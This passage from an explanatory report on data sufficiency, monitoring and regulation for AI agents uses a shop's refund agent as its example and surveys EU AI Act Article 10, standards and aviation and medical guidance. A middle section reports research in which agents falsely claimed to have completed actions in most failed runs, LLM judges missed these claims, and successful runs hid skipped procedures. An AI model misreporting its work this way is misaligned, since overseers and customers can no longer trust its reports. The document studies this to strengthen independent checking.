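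| New season | The frequency of situations | Compare with the same weeks of the previous year |
| New policy | The correct answers | Relabel affected tests and remove outdated training examples |

A new model version needs broad retesting because models from the same family can behave differently. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the accuracy threshold for acting differed by 25 percentage points between two Qwen3.5 models. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends checking whether old failures have returned, whether alarm thresholds have drifted and whether the fallback still works with the new version. The shop should also keep the old version ready in case it needs to switch back.

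### Changes that monitoring can miss

An agent's work can widen without any formal decision. For example, the website might add a link to the refund chat on its warranty page, or a manager might raise the payment limit by £50 several times. If warranty questions start at 2% of conversations and their share grows by 10% a month, each month looks much like the last, but after a year the share is 6.3%. The shop should therefore compare current use with the ODD and the shares it approved at launch. It should also require an owner's approval for every new entry point, tool and limit.

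Retraining an agent on its own past answers can turn its mistakes into training examples. Xie and colleagues found conflicting examples in their training data. A human label might tell the agent to decline one request, while a similar request kept the agent's original wrong answer. Adding human-labelled cases raised the share of correct responses by a relative 10.2%, and using the four judges to correct production examples raised it by a further 4.5%. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training directly on logged episodes made a model worse.

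The shop's safeguards can also recreate the original gap. If clerks take over every dangerous time-out, the agent will complete none of them, and retraining only on completed episodes would leave them all out. The training data should therefore include handovers and what the clerks did next. Clerks should also review a random sample of the agent's decisions, especially refusals, because a customer who is wrongly refused may leave without getting the record corrected. The shop should keep a separate test set whose labels do not come from the agent.

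Logs can omit near misses. If the payment tool blocks a second refund and the log records only completed payments, the episode looks normal. The team will learn of the agent's mistake only if the block fails. The log should include attempted and rejected actions, the payment status at each step and what the agent told the customer.

An agent's closing message is poor evidence of what happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed runs on τ²-Bench. The agent falsely claimed to have completed an action in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, but in 3% of the telecoms failures, where the simulated customer could check the result. This difference supports independent checking, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

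Language-model judges often failed to notice these false claims. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on new tasks. For payments, the shop can do better by comparing every claimed refund with its ledger.

Correct results can also hide near misses. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes. A refund agent that skips the identity check will usually pay an honest customer, and the ledger will look right. The shop can find these episodes by checking the order of the agent's actions as well as the final payment.

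## What laws and standards ask for, and how to document the judgement

Once a team has decided that its data are good enough, a regulator, customer or certifier may have to check that decision. The most detailed legal criterion is Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, and the amended text appears in the European Commission's *Article 10*. Its main requirements are:

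- Training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose.
- As far as that purpose requires, the data must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use.
- Developers must state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent.
- They must identify gaps that prevent compliance with the Act, and how to address them.
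- If a system does not involve training a model, these rules apply only to its test data.

The Act doesn't define "sufficiently representative" or "complete". Nothing in the article requires "representative" to mean a proportional match and "complete" to mean coverage, though that would be a natural reading. The Act also qualifies the two terms differently, requiring data to be representative enough for the purpose and as complete as possible.

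Other parts of the article are more useful to agent developers. A combination of datasets can meet the criteria, which suits a team that keeps a random sample of real use and a separate hazard set. Developers must also look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a shop retrains an agent on the agent's past decisions. They are required to identify only the data gaps that prevent compliance, but they have to find the gaps before they can tell which ones do.

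An agent built entirely from hand-written logic is exempt from the training data requirements, but its test data must still be representative. This exemption doesn't obviously apply to a company that buys a trained language model and adds only instructions and tools, because the system depends on training, yet the company can't inspect the training data. The Omnibus, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, helps somewhat by requiring a model's supplier and the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. If a company puts someone else's system to a high-risk use, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

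The Omnibus did not change the wording on representativeness. It moved the rules on sensitive personal data into a new Article 4a, which matters to a team checking whether its data cover people of different ethnic origins or people with disabilities. The team may process such information to detect and correct bias only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must delete the information once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

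### Which agents the Act covers, and from when

Article 10 does not bind anyone yet. Under the Omnibus, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. These are delays of sixteen and twelve months, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The EU postponed the rules mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were late. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, November 2026) still gave 2 December 2027 as the starting date for a related duty, assessing effects on fundamental rights.

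A system already on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a new underlying model counts as a significant change, an agent whose developer replaces the model every few months will soon lose the exemption.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out its interpretation, and the consultation on them closed in June. According to the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a high-risk system remains high-risk even when humans are involved. Several agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting the work among them.

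| System | Likely position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's refund agent | Not high-risk, since no listed use covers refunds | None |
| The same agent, if it also decides who may buy on credit | Possibly high-risk, as a form of credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| An agent that sifts job applications | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that controls combustion in a gas boiler | A safety component, because failure could cause a fire; high-risk if the boiler needs third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
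| A collision adviser for pilots, or software that drives a car | Mostly governed by aviation or vehicle law, which will adopt corresponding requirements | Set by that law |

The refund agent could be classed as high-risk only through its use, because it is not a safety component either. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems intended solely for purposes such as service efficiency or automation do not have a safety function. The second row shows how easily the classification can change. If a manager lets the agent approve payment by instalments, the change may seem minor, but the shop could become the provider of a high-risk system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation can take on a provider's full obligations by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, even if it did not develop the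 underlying technology.

### The dataset standard that does not exist yet

European standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into something a developer can follow. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. For Article 10, much of the detail is meant to come from a draft standard, prEN 18284. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the draft's scope includes metrics and a method for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness in training, validation and test data.

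Work on the draft standard prEN 18284 began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. In May 2026, Data Protection Report counted three AI Act standards open for public comment, and prEN 18284 was not among them. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from Portail Qualité, still listed it as under development in July.

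The clearest account of the draft standard's content is Davenport (2025), *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, a presentation by the convenor of the responsible working group. The June 2025 draft had clauses on governance, raw data, annotations, the release and maintenance of datasets, and their use in AI. The clause on use in AI stressed the "semantic independence" of test data. The presentation doesn't define the phrase, but it presumably means that a test case should not be a reworded training case.

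Davenport also gave three reasons why the group was not standardising the rule on sensitive data. The rule was a conditional permission, the committee lacked relevant knowledge, and nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". "Sufficiently representative" is similarly hard to standardise. A standard can specify how to measure the match between test data and real use, but its writers can't work out from the word "sufficiently" how much mismatch is acceptable.

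The first edition may also leave known problems unsolved. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if the public consultation on a draft ends favourably, they can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, a trade union confederation, describes a schedule with strict time limits for resolving comments. These measures should bring the standards out sooner, but a developer who relies on a first edition will need to watch for the next one.

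In the meantime, the international series ISO/IEC 5259 covers data quality for machine learning. Its parts do different jobs:

- Part 2 defines measures of data quality, including completeness, balance, diversity and representativeness. A European technical report on data governance draws on them, according to iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*.
- Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality. As Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) records, it does not define detailed methods or metrics.
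- Part 4 describes common processes for preparing training and evaluation data, including labelling, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024).

A supplier who claims to follow "ISO 5259" should therefore say which part it follows. The shop could follow the process in Part 3, with owners and regular reviews, and still have no episodes in its data in which a payment times out.

### Aviation and medicine

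Aviation guidance separates two properties that the AI Act does not distinguish. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects an applicant to show both completeness, meaning that the data cover the ODD, and representativeness, meaning that situations appear in the data in the same proportions as in operation. An applicant seeking approval for a collision adviser therefore needs evidence that the data cover rare encounters and contain the right proportion of common ones. The paper leaves the choice of method largely to the applicant, and the MLEAP project, carried out for EASA, found no single method sufficient.

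EASA then began to turn its guidance into rules with NPA 2025-07, a proposal it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 10. The proposal starts with the aviation domains that the Act names, and EASA intends to extend the framework to others. In 2026, EASA consulted on a third issue of the concept paper, and the Omnibus amended further articles of EU aviation law so that future rules take full account of the Act's high-risk requirements.

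In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers explain how their data represent the people the device is intended for, keep test data independent of development data, and report performance in relevant subgroups. Manufacturers that use data from foreign hospitals should also explain why those data apply to American patients and medical practice. These are recommendations, but a manufacturer that ignores them can expect questions before the FDA allows the device on the market.

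A team that followed only the medical approach might sample an agent's customers by age and dialect but never vary the state of the payment tool, while a team that followed only the aviation approach might cover every tool failure but use conversations in only one dialect. Article 10 mentions both the people and the setting, so the data for a high-risk agent need to represent both.

The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model and the tests that each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. Other fields could learn from this procedure. The shop, for example, could decide now which tests a new version of its refund agent must pass, before anyone favours a particular version.

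### Deriving data requirements from a hazard

None of these rules specifies how much data is sufficient for a particular danger. A workable answer from University of York guidance is that training data must be sufficient to ensure that the trained algorithm satisfies its defined safety requirements, so the data needed depends on what the system must not do.

AMLAS, a method that York researchers published in 2021, builds a safety argument on this idea. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from the hazards of the whole system. They then use these to set requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and justify those data requirements. Next, they check the datasets against them and record the argument with its evidence. Later stages do the same for the model's training, verification and deployment.

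For the refund agent, one safety requirement might be that it never attempts a second payment without first checking the ledger. The data requirements could be:

- **Relevant:** episodes use the shop's own payment tool, or a working copy that fails in the same ways.
- **Complete:** payments time out both before and after the money leaves, for every type of request and for ordinary and pressing customers.
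- **Accurate:** the ledger determines whether the money left, whatever the agent told the customer.
- **Balanced:** there are enough time-outs to learn from and test, although they are rare in real use.

An assessor can now object to something specific, such as the absence of disputed charges among the time-outs. The method's weakness is that it depends on the initial list of hazards. If nobody thinks of thieves with stolen accounts, the argument can be complete and well documented and still include no requirement about them.

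### A file that an assessor can check

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and the Commission must produce a simplified form for smaller companies. The refund agent probably needs no such file by law, but its managers need one if they want to know later what they approved. The file should identify the exact model, instructions, tools and datasets, because the evidence applies only to that combination. The other entries might look like this (all details are invented):

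| Entry | What the shop records | How an assessor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| ODD version | Version 1.4, dated 3 March, with the agent's permissions and payment limit | Compare it with the live agent's settings |
| Matrix | Distinct tasks in each of 56 cells, with real and synthetic ones separate, and reasons for removing four impossible cells | Retag a random sample and read every episode in the thinnest cells |
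| Reference distribution | A random sample from a four-week pilot, without the conversations that the fraud filter diverted | Look for missing seasons and users, then compare it with a later month |
| Thresholds | Set on 10 March, a week before testing, with the harm that justifies each one | Check the dates, and count every test run, including abandoned ones |
| Accepted gaps | Purchases split between two cards, accepted by the head of payments with a limit on expected losses | Confirm that this person had the authority and saw the evidence |
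| Expiry | 30 September, or earlier if the shop adds a tool, a user group or a new model version | Check whether any of these events has happened |

The date on the thresholds matters especially, because a team that sees its results first can always find a reason why 94% was enough. Recording abandoned runs prevents a less obvious abuse, in which a team repeats the test until the agent passes and files only the successful run, which looks convincing on its own. If the pass mark is 30 episodes without a failure, an agent that really fails in 10% of episodes has only a 4% chance of passing on a single attempt. If the team draws a new set of 30 after each failed attempt, the agent has a 58% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

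The person who accepts a gap in the data should be accountable for any harm it causes, and preferably not also responsible for meeting the launch date. Naming "the project team" helps little, because then no individual is responsible for withdrawing the acceptance when conditions change.

### One claim about the refund agent

A file is easier to challenge if it makes narrow claims. "The test data are representative" gives an assessor almost nothing to test. The shop could instead make this claim, with invented figures:

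**Claim.** Under ODD version 1.4, in fewer than 1% of episodes where a payment times out and the customer presses for the money, the agent attempts another payment without checking the ledger.

**Evidence.** The shop ran 300 distinct test episodes and found no such attempt. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%, which meets the threshold set before testing. The episodes include time-outs before and after the money left.

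The strongest objection is that only 40 of the 300 episodes came from clerks' records. A language model wrote the other 260 and played the customers, who may have been milder than real ones. If the synthetic episodes don't resemble real conversations, only the 40 count as evidence, and the upper bound on the rate of unchecked attempts is 7.2%. At 40 such conversations a week, a 1% rate would mean about 21 unchecked attempts a year, and a 7.2% rate about 150.

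The shop could respond to this objection by testing whether synthetic and real episodes give similar results, which the total of 300 episodes does not show. It could run an older, weaker version of the agent on both. Suppose that version failed in 39 of the 260 synthetic episodes and 6 of the 40 real ones, or 15% in each case. The matching rates would be encouraging, but six failures in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 30%, so the two kinds of episode could still differ considerably.

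An honest claim would cover only the test conditions, so the shop should rely on the payment tool's block on second payments to protect the money. With that block in place, the shop can launch the agent, log each unchecked attempt, and let the claim expire after eight weeks. By then it should have about 300 real episodes to support a new claim.

### Whether regulators should fix the numbers

The shop chose its own 1% threshold, and another shop could choose 5%. Regulators could remedy this by setting common figures, such as 300 distinct episodes for every hazardous cell. Buyers could then compare agents more easily, and inspectors could reject a file without having to argue over what "sufficiently" means. Developers eager to launch would also find it harder to convince themselves that sparse data were adequate.

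Self-assessment is also a concern in other parts of the AI Act. Uuk reports an open letter in which several civil society groups argue that the most demanding obligations for the most powerful general-purpose models rest on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

The argument against fixed numbers is that they may measure the wrong thing precisely. A company that uses coarse cells can report higher coverage than a more careful competitor. Applying the same minimum everywhere would require too much evidence about gift wrapping and perhaps too little about irreversible payments. A fixed target also gives developers a reason to produce whatever episodes are easiest to count. A regulator could require episodes to be realistic and distinct, but an assessor would then have to judge what is realistic, and the number alone would no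 longer determine whether the data are adequate.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether different systems do the same job in the same conditions. For collision avoidance, the same physics applies to every aircraft, so an authority can prescribe the variables, the bins and the number of tests in each, and a common threshold makes sense. Online shops have different policies, payment systems and customers, and a single threshold for all their agents would hide those differences.

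For work of the second kind, regulators would do better to standardise the method of reporting. They could require every developer to count distinct tasks, separate real data from synthetic, give an upper bound for each serious hazard and disclose all test runs. The developer would still set the threshold, but would have to set it before testing and express it as expected harm. A manager who might approve a 5% failure rate without much thought may consider it more carefully if the file shows that it allows about 100 unchecked payment attempts a year.
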